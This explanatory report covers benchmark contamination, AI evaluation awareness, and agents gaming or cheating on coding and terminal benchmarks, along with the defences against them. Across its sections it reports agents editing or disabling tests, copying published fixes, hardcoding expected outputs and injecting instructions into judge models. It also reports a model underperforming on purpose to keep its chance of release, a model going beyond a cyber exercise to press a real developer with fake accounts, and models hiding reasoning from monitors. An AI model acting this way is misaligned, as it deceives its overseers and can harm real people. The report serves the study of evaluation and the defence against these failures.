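To see how much leaks had raised the scores, the GAIR researchers marked every leaked item wrong and kept the total number of items the same. They call the result the Anti-Hack score.

| Base model | Average over 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
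| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. Its HumanEval score drops from 100% to 3.66%, and its GSM8K score from 91% to 17%.

The method understates ability because it marks every leaked item wrong, as if the model could not have solved it without having seen it. On HumanEval, 158 of the 164 problems leaked. ERNIE solved all six of the others but scored only 3.66%, the highest score possible with that many leaks. If the leaked items were dropped from the total instead, its average would be about 84, still the highest of the four.

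That figure is probably too high, because the remaining items may include leaked ones that the probe missed. On GPQA-Main, ERNIE got about 76% of the leaked questions right but only 50% of the others, which is roughly what the other three models score on the whole set. ERNIE's original average therefore can't establish that it is the strongest model, although the change in ranking doesn't prove that it is the weakest.

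The small drops for the two cleanest models, DeepSeek and Hy3, are also overstated. More than a third of the drop comes from the WinoGrande matches, which the researchers discount as evidence but still mark wrong.

### Rules that only the hidden tests contain

Agents may reveal that they know how a task is scored, though they don't usually recite test questions. Terminal-Bench gives an agent a job on a command line, then checks the result with tests the agent can't see. Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) examined an agent model from Moonshot AI in a technical report for R40 Research, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recounts their finding that in 23.3% of attempts, K3.1 cited rules that appear only in the hidden tests, as though the task had told it to follow them. The earlier model, Kimi K3, did so in none of its attempts.

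Schaeffer and Räuker then edited a task file so that it contradicted one of these rules, and K3.1 kept applying the old rule. This is better evidence than the count, because a model that had only guessed a sensible rule should drop it when the instructions require something else, although models do sometimes overlook instructions.

The GAIR researchers repeated the study on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt per task. They first let each model work normally. A model judge looked for hidden rules that appeared in neither the instructions nor the output of the model's tools, and found candidates in 9 of 63 tasks for K3.1 and 1 of 63 for K3. The researchers then asked each model to list its instructions and wrote the opening of its reasoning for it, which raised the counts to 34 of 66 tasks for K3.1 and 6 of 66 for K3.

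One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. It gives no vocal ranges, but K3.1 listed the four ranges the hidden test checks. If these are the usual textbook ranges, a model could supply them without having seen the test. A task about radioactivity in food provides stronger evidence that K3.1 had seen the test. K3.1 considered an extra correction that seemed physically justified, but rejected it because of a prohibition it attributed to its instructions. The task contains no such prohibition, and K3.1's answer fell within the range the hidden test accepts.

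The researchers call these results candidates because an automatic judge identified them. Asking a model to list its instructions also encourages it to make some up, so the 51.5% rate for K3.1 doesn't measure how often it uses hidden rules in ordinary work. Recalling a rule also doesn't prove that the test file itself was in the training data. If the developer rewarded the model for passing the same tests during post-training, the model could have learned the rule by seeing which attempts were rewarded. In either case, the developer would have trained the model on the test, and a pass would be poor evidence of how it handles a new task.

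### Training on lookalike tasks

Developers can raise a benchmark score without using any of its items. They can generate similar tasks, practise the answer format, or train toward whatever the scorer seems to reward. The GAIR researchers call this "benchmaxxing". An exact-match probe can't detect it, because there is no test item to recite. The main sign is a high score that drops when the tasks are slightly changed. The researchers reproduced drops of 13 to 16 points on MaxxBench's modified coding tasks. Memorised test items could also cause a drop like that.

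Practice on similar tasks can teach a real skill, so a model trained on thousands of software repairs may well get better at repairing software. Its score becomes misleading when people use it to predict performance on work unlike the benchmark. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, for example, training on more Arena data roughly doubled a model's win rate on similar prompts, but that result doesn't show how much the model improved at anything else.

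Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, suggest that general knowledge of how benchmarks work may be enough to raise scores. For example, a model might do better on security tests because it has learned the usual structure of a hacking competition. They have not tested this hypothesis. If they are right, keeping test items out of the training data won't be enough to prevent the problem, and old, widely discussed benchmarks will be at the greatest risk.

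### Keeping test items secret

A *canary string* is a unique piece of random text that the makers of a benchmark put in its files. Developers can use it to find those files and remove them from their training data, but the method relies on them to do so. Outsiders can check whether a model reproduces the string, which would be evidence that the training data included a marked file. A model that can't reproduce it may still have seen the questions, because people often copy a question to a forum or convert a dataset to another format without keeping the string.

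Encrypting a benchmark's files stops web crawlers from reading the questions. But everyone who runs the benchmark needs the key and can post a decrypted copy. GPQA comes in a password-protected file with a request not to publish the questions, yet ERNIE recited more than a third of GPQA-Main. Encryption is also weak protection against an agent that can search the web for the file and its key during a run.

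A secret test set gives better protection if it stays secret. But to test a company's model, an evaluator usually has to send the questions to the company's computers and trust the company not to keep them for training. Secrecy also doesn't prevent adaptive reuse, as ARC Prize found with its 100 private tasks. Developers who know roughly what the tasks involve can still train on similar ones.

The larger drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't look for defects. Independent researchers found the faulty seaborn test, the parser errors in SWE-bench Verified and the τ-bench tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing. They found these because they had the tasks and the scoring code. Outsiders also can't use the GAIR probe to check whether a secret test set has leaked, because the probe compares the model's output with the test set. Users of a secret benchmark have to rely on its makers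 to find both defects and leaks.

As a compromise, the makers can publish a sample of the tasks, let a few outside auditors examine the rest, and release everything once they retire the set. Abdelnabi and colleagues propose keeping a stable set for comparisons over time and adding a second set built from recent material. A published sample lets outsiders check the general design, but it doesn't reveal mistakes in individual hidden tasks, and it gives developers something to imitate. For a benchmark that affects important decisions, auditors with full access seem the better protection because they can find those mistakes without making the tasks public.

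### Suspecting a test

Keeping a test secret does not stop a model from recognising it as a test. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*, and the simplest way to measure it is to look for signs of it in the reasoning the model writes as it works.

LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* analyses 2,544 runs of Kimi K3 on biology benchmarks. In about 61% of them, the model mentioned a grader or a reference solution, or speculated about how the test was made. The figure was 28% for Claude Sonnet 5, 10% to 14% for three GPT-5.6 models, and zero for Grok 4.5.

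LatchBio counted keywords and regards its figures as lower bounds, since a model can express suspicion in other words. The search can also overcount, because one of its patterns would match phrases that express no suspicion, such as "how the question is worded".

Other tests have found that newer models often consider the possibility that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, studied an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

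In its own audits, Anthropic measured how far a model's belief that it was being tested had affected its choices. An investigator examined the model's internal states, and a judge rated the effect from 1 to 10. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the results from Anthropic's system card, the safety document published with the model. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A rating of 6 requires a link between the belief and a specific choice, so this narrower figure can't be compared with the 96%, which covers any consideration of being tested.

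Written reasoning may also become less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the UK AISI findings, concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The earlier models managed only problems of about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to. A transcript that never mentions a test is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that the model didn't suspect one, though none of this proves that models hide their suspicions in ordinary use.

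### Acting on the suspicion

How much a suspicion matters depends on whether the model acts on it. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs and suspects a test in a share *s* of them. If suspicion has no effect, the 1% stands. If the model always behaves well when suspicious, all the misbehaviour comes from the other runs, where its rate is

1% / (1 − *s*).

The rate in unsuspicious runs is 1.8% when *s* is 43% and 25% when *s* is 96%. These are worst cases that assume the two groups of runs are otherwise alike, but they show why a count of suspicious runs isn't enough to judge a safety test. cheema makes this criticism of the Mythos 5.2 system card, which offers little or no estimate of how far awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

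Researchers can estimate how much recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by varying the model's suspicion that it is being tested while keeping the task the same. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker describes an experiment on covert behaviour, meaning actions a model secretly takes against its instructions. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers removed passages about being tested from the model's reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such passages from other transcripts. The model therefore behaved better at least in part because it thought it was being tested.

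The edits did not explain all of the model's good behaviour, and the speaker says removing the visible text may not remove the underlying belief that it is being tested. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic worked on this problem with an earlier model, Mythos Preview, by looking for unspoken awareness of testing in its internal activity and then studying the effect of suppressing that awareness.

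A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave better. An overview on the forum LessWrong, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, describes tests of Meta's Muse Spark by Apollo Research, a company that evaluates models for deception. In its reasoning, the model mentioned Apollo by name and identified the scenarios as traps. It still took covert actions, and deliberately underperformed to avoid losing its chance of release.

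A model can also be wrong about being in a test. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

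Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation for UK AISI. The model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so mistakenly believing it was in a test can't fully explain what it did. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real.

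Good behaviour is harder to interpret because the model may have recognised the test. XenoSpectrum reports that newer models did better in this kind of exercise, and that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree on whether training or test recognition explains the improvement.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also affect ordinary scores. In one biology task, Kimi K3 calculated that the strongest result was 17.49 but reported 17.45, because that value matched the answer it thought the task's designer wanted. Across its benchmarks, LatchBio found that runs showing test awareness tended to score lower and used about four times as much text. LatchBio takes this as a sign that its benchmarks resist gaming, but difficult tasks could produce the same pattern, since a struggling model writes more, has more chances to mention a grader, and fails more often.

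### Making tests more realistic

AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises developers to build test environments with realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal to a model that it is being tested.

LatchBio's results show how difficult it is to remove every clue that a task is a test. One of its benchmarks checks whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, and some of its tasks tell the agent to save its answer in a file named "eval_answer.json". In other tasks, LatchBio removed all references to evaluation. K3 showed test awareness in 26% of runs with the references and 29% without them. LatchBio concludes that this awareness comes from the model and not from the wording. But the tasks without the references told the agent to write "finished" in a file at the end, and K3 treated that instruction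 as a sign of a test harness. The two sets of tasks also involved different kinds of work, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording.

Realism can also be dangerous. UK AISI's exercise had real internet access, which let a mistaken model reach real people, and the institute no longer provides it by default. A convincing simulation avoids that risk but takes more work, and its makers can't be sure they have removed every clue a future model might notice.

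Evaluators can supplement staged tests by monitoring models in real work, where there is no test to recognise. AIAIAI.FYI reports that OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use. Evaluators can also run the same staged tasks with clues that they are tests deliberately added and removed, then publish the difference in behaviour beside the score. A small difference would be some reassurance that the model behaves the same when a task looks like a test, though it may have treated both versions as tests.

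## How do AI agents pass a check without doing the task?

An agent can pass a test without doing the work, even if it has never seen the test and doesn't suspect it is being tested. It has a command line and often internet access, so it can look for the answer or change the files the harness uses to calculate the score. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides this behaviour into two kinds. In *solution contamination*, the agent finds information that gives away the solution, such as a published answer. Unlike contamination of training data, this happens during the run. In *grader gaming*, the agent exploits a gap in the scoring to earn a high score for work that misses the purpose of the task.

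### How often agents cheat in ordinary runs

In late 2025, CAISI used a language model to search the logs of its own earlier evaluations for cheating, and people checked each successful case it reported. On most benchmarks, successful cheating was rare. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles in which the agent must find a secret string. GPT-5 solved three with the help of answers or walkthroughs it found online, and o3 solved one that way. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up the repaired code in a newer version of the library. o4-mini passed five tasks with code that satisfied the tests but would not work as a real repair, including one where it switched off the failing check.

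Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. Every model tested on Cybench tried at least once to guess the secret string, and none succeeded. Some agents edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the harness restores the original tests before scoring. CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases. It also collected the logs for other purposes, with different models and numbers of runs on each benchmark, so the counts are a poor basis for comparing models.

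Cursor, which sells a coding tool, found far more cheating in a newer model. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes Cursor's 2026 audit of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. An auditing agent read each problem and the full record of the run, then judged whether the model had retrieved the known fix, without knowing whether the run had passed. The model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs. In 57% of all runs, it found the accepted fix on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's version history, which came packaged with the code.

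Jain then removed the history and blocked network access except to a list of sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

Opus 4.8 could apparently solve most of the tasks behind the 63% figure without copying the published fix. Its score fell by 14 points when the network was blocked, but would have fallen by about 55 if it had needed the fix every time it copied one. This comparison is rough, because blocking the network also removes documentation that an honest programmer would use. Jain adds that the results depend on the prompt, and that attempts to cheat rose when the instructions told the model to keep working without stopping. Cursor has an interest in the findings because it promotes its own private benchmark, although its model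 had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro.

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) studied how cheating changed from one model to the next. They work at Scale AI, which created SWE-bench Pro. Language-model judges read 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. A run counted as a violation only if its record showed a specific way around the task, evidence that the agent chose it knowingly, and a connection to the score. The table gives the share of passed SWE-bench Pro tasks with at least one violation.

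| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The fall in the last column may not mean that the latest models are more honest. Luo and colleagues did not standardise access to the version history or the network, so some groups of runs may have had access that others lacked. A model that stops copying may also fail the task, and failed tasks are not counted. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those. But these failures explain only a small part of the fall, since Fable 5 had also cheated on 67% of the tasks that both models passed.

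### Tests designed to expose cheating

Anyone auditing ordinary runs has to judge what the agent was trying to do. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes this easier by using coding tasks that an agent cannot pass honestly. It takes existing tasks and changes the tests to contradict the written specification. In one task, the specification implies that the answer is 2, but the changed test requires 3. The agent is told to follow the specification and to stop and explain if a test is wrong, so any pass violates its instructions.

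Researchers altered coding tasks so that an agent could pass them only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which they had changed one expected value and 54% of those to which they had added a test that contradicted an existing one. On LiveCodeBench, which has shorter, self-contained problems, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one changed value. Its rate of cheating on tasks it can solve may be much lower than these rates.

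In the experiments, cheating also depended on the instructions and the agent's access to the tests. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated on 33%. Hiding the tests cut cheating to near zero on the SWE-bench tasks, but agents also did worse on the original, solvable versions. Making the tests read-only restored performance on the solvable versions and stopped agents from rewriting the tests, but *ImpossibleBench* reports that agents could still write code that treated the tested cases specially.

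Another approach is to show the agent one set of tests and hide another. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 programs, ranging from a reader for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000). The visible tests check each feature separately. The hidden tests combine the same features without adding requirements, so a program that meets the specification should pass both sets.

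Every frontier agent came close to full marks on the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates was larger for larger programs. The 90th percentile of this gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, so it doesn't predict the gap well for any single run.

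In the most extreme case, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. It wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it produced a 2,900-line table of stored outputs for the visible tests. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program choosing between versions kept the table because it had the higher visible score.

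Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between pass rates on visible and hidden tests reward hacking, but they found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent had built features that worked separately but failed together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones for this reason. The difference is therefore a useful measure of how far visible tests overstate a program's quality, but a poor measure of cheating. Adding visible tests that combined features reduced the difference from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task.

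### Eight classes of weakness

In May 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the harness for what an agent could do, rather than starting from what agents had done, as the studies above did. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game* (2026) reviews published cases of reward hacking and sorts their causes into eight classes. It also provides the Agent-Eval Checklist, 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark makers to answer before release. The table pairs each class with repairs based on the checklist.

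| Class | Weakness | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the scorer share an environment, so the agent can alter what the scorer runs | Run the scorer outside the agent's container, on files copied out of it |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution on disk or online | Keep answers out of the agent's files and restrict its network access |
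| Remote code execution | The scorer runs text from the agent as code | Treat the text as data and check that it has the expected format |
| Prompt injection of a model judge | The agent's answer contains instructions to the judge | Mark off the agent's text and cross-check verdicts with fixed rules |
| Weak string matching | A long or vague answer passes because it contains the right word | Require a close match and test the scorer on answers it should reject |
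| Gaps in the scoring logic | A crash, or a check that never runs, doesn't count as a failure | Run an agent that submits nothing and investigate any score above zero |
| Trust in untrusted output | The harness reads the score from a file or log that the agent can write | Verify the scoring scripts and keep results where the agent can't change them |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require | Grant only what each task needs |

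The do-nothing agent on τ-bench passed because of a gap in the scoring logic. Excessive permissions rarely cause a false pass by themselves, but they make the other weaknesses easier to exploit. For example, internet access undermines a score only if the agent can find something useful online.

A person can work through the checklist, but each new benchmark or revision needs another pass. Wang and colleagues therefore built BenchJack, an automated auditor that runs a coding agent through three stages:

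1. **Reconnaissance.** The agent reads the benchmark's code and finds the scoring functions, the task files and every place where the agent's output reaches the scorer.
2. **Flaw scan.** It checks the code against the eight classes, with help from programs that search for known dangerous patterns. It records each flaw with its location, its severity and the tasks affected.
3. **Exploit construction.** It builds an attack that earns the highest possible score without doing the tasks, runs it, and improves it.

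The attack has to go through the benchmark's official entry point, use an ordinary agent, and rely only on information and actions available to a model during a real evaluation. Anyone who controls the harness can print a perfect score, so the attack must show that the system under test could have obtained one.

Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench and OSWorld. The benchmarks have about 8,600 tasks in total, covering software repair, machine learning, websites, desktop computing and networks. BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws and built a working attack for every benchmark. On nine of the ten, the attack got a near-perfect score without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks vary too much for one attack to cover them all.

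The working attacks are stronger evidence than the count of 219 flaws, because a successful attack proves that the flaws it uses are real, while many of the others may be impossible to exploit by themselves. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in the benchmark. Isolation failures were less common than some other kinds, but one of them could often expose the whole benchmark. A team that fixes the most common kinds first could therefore spend its time on dozens of small defects and leave the most damaging one unfixed.

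### Why the first patches failed

Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent repair each benchmark. They tested each repair by rerunning the original attack, and by having BenchJack audit the repaired benchmark and build a new attack.

The repairs stopped nearly all of the original attacks on almost every benchmark. But a fresh audit found that they had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were among those that remained highly exploitable. A maintainer who had only repeated the old attacks would have concluded that the benchmarks were safe.

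The four benchmarks that improved were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10% of their tasks were exploitable, and BenchJack found no working attack on WebArena or OSWorld. The same coding tool, Claude Code, powered both the attacks and the repairs, and a stronger or different attacker might find a way to exploit WebArena or OSWorld that BenchJack missed.

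Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to design. The benchmarks that stayed repaired tended to have strong isolation, fixed scoring rules and well-defined output formats. Where the agent and the scorer ran in the same process, the agent could get around the patches. This explanation does not fit every case neatly, since the main flaws they list for SWE-bench Pro include an isolation failure. But it explains why patching can go on indefinitely. In a shared environment, the scorer depends on many files, programs and libraries that the agent can change, and a patch usually protects only some of them.

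One task in a collection called SETA asks an agent to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to pass without a working display: fake software packages, a fake running process, and a fake version of the program that reports the screen sizes. Blocking any one of these leaves the other two available. Running the scorer elsewhere would prevent the agent from replacing the programs the scorer uses, but the task would then need another way to deliver the finished display for checking.

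### Separating the agent from the scorer

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, measured the effects of isolation and patching separately. Starting with 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, they first moved scoring to a separate sandbox that received only the files an honest solution would produce. Then one agent repeatedly attacked the isolated scorer while a second agent, running on the same model, patched it. The system accepted a patch only if the scorer still passed known good solutions and a fresh agent could still solve the task honestly. Without those checks, a patch could look successful by making the scorer reject nearly everything.

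The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the one used for the repairs, attacked the tasks.

| What the attacker had | Original tasks | After isolation | After isolation and patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task description | 70% | 30% | 12% |
| Hints from published exploits | 95% | 18% | 5% |
| The scorer's code | 99% | 96% | 63% |
| Honest attempts at the task | 93% | 94% | 91% |

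In the first two rows, isolation stopped far more successful attacks than patching, without reducing honest success. But it made almost no difference when the attacker could read the scorer's code, because such an attacker can see which outputs the scorer will wrongly accept and doesn't need to tamper with it. Only patching helped in that case, and 63% of attacks still succeeded. A benchmark that publishes its scoring code therefore needs better checks as well as a separate sandbox.

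Patching can work very well when many tasks share one small scorer. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast programs for graphics chips, uses the same scoring code for every task. Zhong and colleagues combined the patches found on different tasks and cut the success rate of published exploits from 62% to zero. On Terminal-Bench, where each task has its own tests, the same method cut that rate only from 50% to 39%. Some of the KernelBench patches, though, were a form of isolation, such as running the submitted program in a separate process.

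*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) compared several protections against reward hacking. Human annotators identified 419 episodes of reward hacking in 178 sets of task files, and the researchers worked out which episodes each protection would have made impossible. The most effective protection was running the scorer in a separate environment, which would have closed the routes in 82% to 95% of the affected tasks for four kinds of weakness: seeing hidden material, changing the scorer's files, adding undeclared files, and forging the result. Running the agent without administrator rights would have closed about half of the first two kinds.

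No form of isolation helped when a scorer treated a crash or malformed result as a pass, or when it accepted the wrong thing as success. In a theorem-proving task, for example, an agent submitted a file that turned off part of the proof checker and then "proved" the goal. The scorer ran in a separate environment and processed the file as designed.

Blocking the network closed only 2% of the routes that Zheng and colleagues studied, whereas Cursor found that most copying on SWE-bench Pro came through the web. These results are compatible because SWE-bench Pro consists of old bugs with fixes on public websites, while most of the exploits Zheng and colleagues collected used files inside the agent's own environment. The best protection for a benchmark therefore depends on where its answers are. The estimates come from past episodes, and an agent that finds one route closed may look for another.

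### What agents can exploit and what they do exploit

A near-perfect BenchJack score means that a determined attacker could have obtained a benchmark's published scores without doing the work, not that those scores are false. Results for Terminal-Bench show how much an attack's success depends on who is attacking.

| Attacker | Terminal-Bench tasks affected |
|---|---|
| BenchJack, which reads the benchmark's code | Nearly all of 89 |
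| Agents told to cheat, without the scorer's code (Zhong and colleagues) | 13 of 89 |
| The same kind of test in a later audit (Zeng and colleagues) | 47 of 89 |
| Agents told to do the task (Luo and colleagues) | 0% to 13% of passed tasks, depending on the model |

The rows use different versions of the benchmark, but the gaps between their results are too large for that to matter much. Readers who took the first row as the rate of cheating would dismiss a lot of honest work. The last row doesn't prove the benchmark is safe, and if maintainers assumed it did, they would leave a weakness that the next model might use, as happened between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Pro.

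One agent can pass a task by doing it, while another passes the same task without doing it. Zheng and colleagues describe a task in which an agent must work out which customer records refer to the same customer. One agent built a program to match the records. Another downloaded the hidden answers from a public website and put them into the required format. Both received full marks. Only the second score is false, but the task has a weakness whether or not an agent exploits it.

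A few tasks can account for all the cheating in a large set of runs. The developers of Occamy-1.0, an open model for office work, audited 4,352 runs and confirmed four cases of reward hacking, all on one task. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) attributes them mainly to a defect in the task rather than deception by the model. The developers now add the scoring files only after sealing off the agent.

Cheating rates are hard to compare across studies because researchers count different things. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, counts an attempt even if the harness blocked it or the agent reversed it. But the agent's commands, not just its reasoning, must show what it was trying to do, and a person must confirm the finding. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) uses a model judge to give each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A first step toward an exploit scores around 0.3, and a deliberate bypass in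 the submitted work scores at least 0.85. CAISI's main counts include only successes. If an agent edits the tests and the harness restores them, the run could count as cheating in *OWE-Bench*, fall somewhere on *SWE-Marathon*'s scale, and be left out of CAISI's main counts.

In the BenchShield collection, 69% of the 456 runs contain reward hacking, but this is weak evidence of how often agents cheat in normal use. The researchers selected the runs from more than 31,000 and included some in which they or others had asked the agent to cheat.

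### Prevention before release and transcript review afterwards

Repairing a check before release protects every later run and keeps false scores out of leaderboards and training programs. The second benefit may be more important because, as *Occamy-1.0* warns, training on successful runs can turn an accidental exploit into a regular strategy.

Preventing this depends on finding the weaknesses first, and audit tools can miss many of them. In a comparison by Zheng and colleagues, BenchJack found every step in only 23% of the known exploit routes on Terminal-Bench 3, but 94% on ClawsBench, where the tasks closely resemble one another. Their own tool, BenchShield, found 77% to 100% across three benchmarks. They ran BenchJack without its exploit-building stage, so the comparison covers only its ability to spot flaws. Even so, an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a varied benchmark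 has no weaknesses left.

Transcript review means reading the record of what an agent did. A language model usually does this because there is too much for people to read. The review can reveal a way of cheating that nobody predicted, and it shows which scores need correcting. CAISI gives its reviewing model a list of known kinds of cheating for each benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count, and an "other" category for anything unexpected.

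Cheating is hard to detect when a single command can be the only sign of it in a very long record. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) presents HackBench, a collection of 169 research runs that contain reward hacking. The median run is more than a million characters long and has 264 commands, one of which is a hack. Researchers inserted the hacks in 128 of the runs, so the collection is a test for reviewers rather than a sample of natural behaviour.

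Reviewers also do worse on complicated work. Every pass on *ImpossibleBench* is a violation, which makes it an unusually clear test of reviewers. Model reviewers caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short LiveCodeBench problems, but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. A reviewer that catches half of all cheating can show that a benchmark has a problem, but its approval isn't enough to establish that a particular pass is honest.

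A transcript leaves out events outside the agent's view, such as which files reached the scorer and where the final score came from. When Zheng and colleagues gave a model only the transcript and the result, it classified 36% of runs correctly. With the harness's records as well, their system was right on 96% of the runs where it reached a verdict, but it gave no verdict on about one run in eight. They had chosen tasks where inspecting the files was not enough to classify a run, so 36% is probably lower than a reviewer would achieve on ordinary runs. Full review with their system cost $5 to $10 per run, which is affordable for a release decision but expensive for every run during training.

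Human disagreement also limits how reliably unearned passes can be identified. Two of the researchers at Scale AI independently labelled 39 passing runs as legitimate or unearned, and they agreed on 34 (87%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of the two was consistently stricter. The automated judges matched the humans on all 31 runs where both researchers had chosen the same detailed label. This shows that the judges handle clear cases well, but it doesn't test them on disputed ones.

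Replaying a recorded command and running new agents work best together, as a repair to one SWE-bench Pro task shows. Luo and colleagues blocked access to a protected part of the version history, and the recorded command no longer worked when they replayed it. They then ran new agents on the repaired task and reviewed the transcripts. In one of seven attempts, the agent read the protected material from a second copy elsewhere in the container. The replay had missed this copy because it tested only the route that the first agent took. After they removed the copy, no agent in the new runs accessed the material, and one passed honestly.

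For a team with limited time, the evidence favours isolating the scorer first, because this single change blocks many ways to cheat and has almost no effect on honest agents. The team can then run an agent that does nothing, have another agent attack the harness, and review passing runs whenever a new model arrives. Reviewing only passing runs will miss failed attempts to cheat, which do not inflate the current score but show where a more capable agent may succeed.

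## Why does an unchanged harness give different results later?

A team can run the same agent on the same tasks with the same scoring code in January and June and get different scores. The difference may be due to chance, because most agents and some tests behave differently from run to run. Or the harness may have drifted, meaning that something it depends on has changed, such as a software library, a website or the machine it runs on. More runs average out chance, but they can't remove drift, because they only give a more precise estimate of the new average.

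### How much a score varies by chance

The standard error of a pass rate is the typical distance between the score and the true rate. For a pass rate *p* on *n* independent tasks, each run once, it is

SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

A score of 70% on 89 tasks, the number in Terminal-Bench, has a standard error of √(0.21/89), or 4.9 percentage points. On 500 tasks, the standard error is 2.0 points. A score usually falls within two standard errors of the true rate, so the result on 89 tasks is compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 80%.

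Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits this error into two parts. Tasks differ in difficulty, so another sample of tasks would give another score. An agent may also solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. If the agent attempts each task *r* times, the standard error becomes

SE = √( (*V*tasks + *V*runs / *r*) / *n* )

*V*tasks is the variance between tasks in the agent's chance of success, and *V*runs is the average variance between runs of the same task. Adding runs reduces only the part that comes from *V*runs, while adding tasks reduces both parts.

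Suppose two agents each score 70% on 500 tasks. The first always solves the same 350 tasks and fails the other 150. Running it ten times gives the same score each time, and its standard error stays at 2.0 points because a different set of 500 tasks might have been harder. The second has a 70% chance of solving each task, so averaging ten runs cuts its standard error to 0.6 points.

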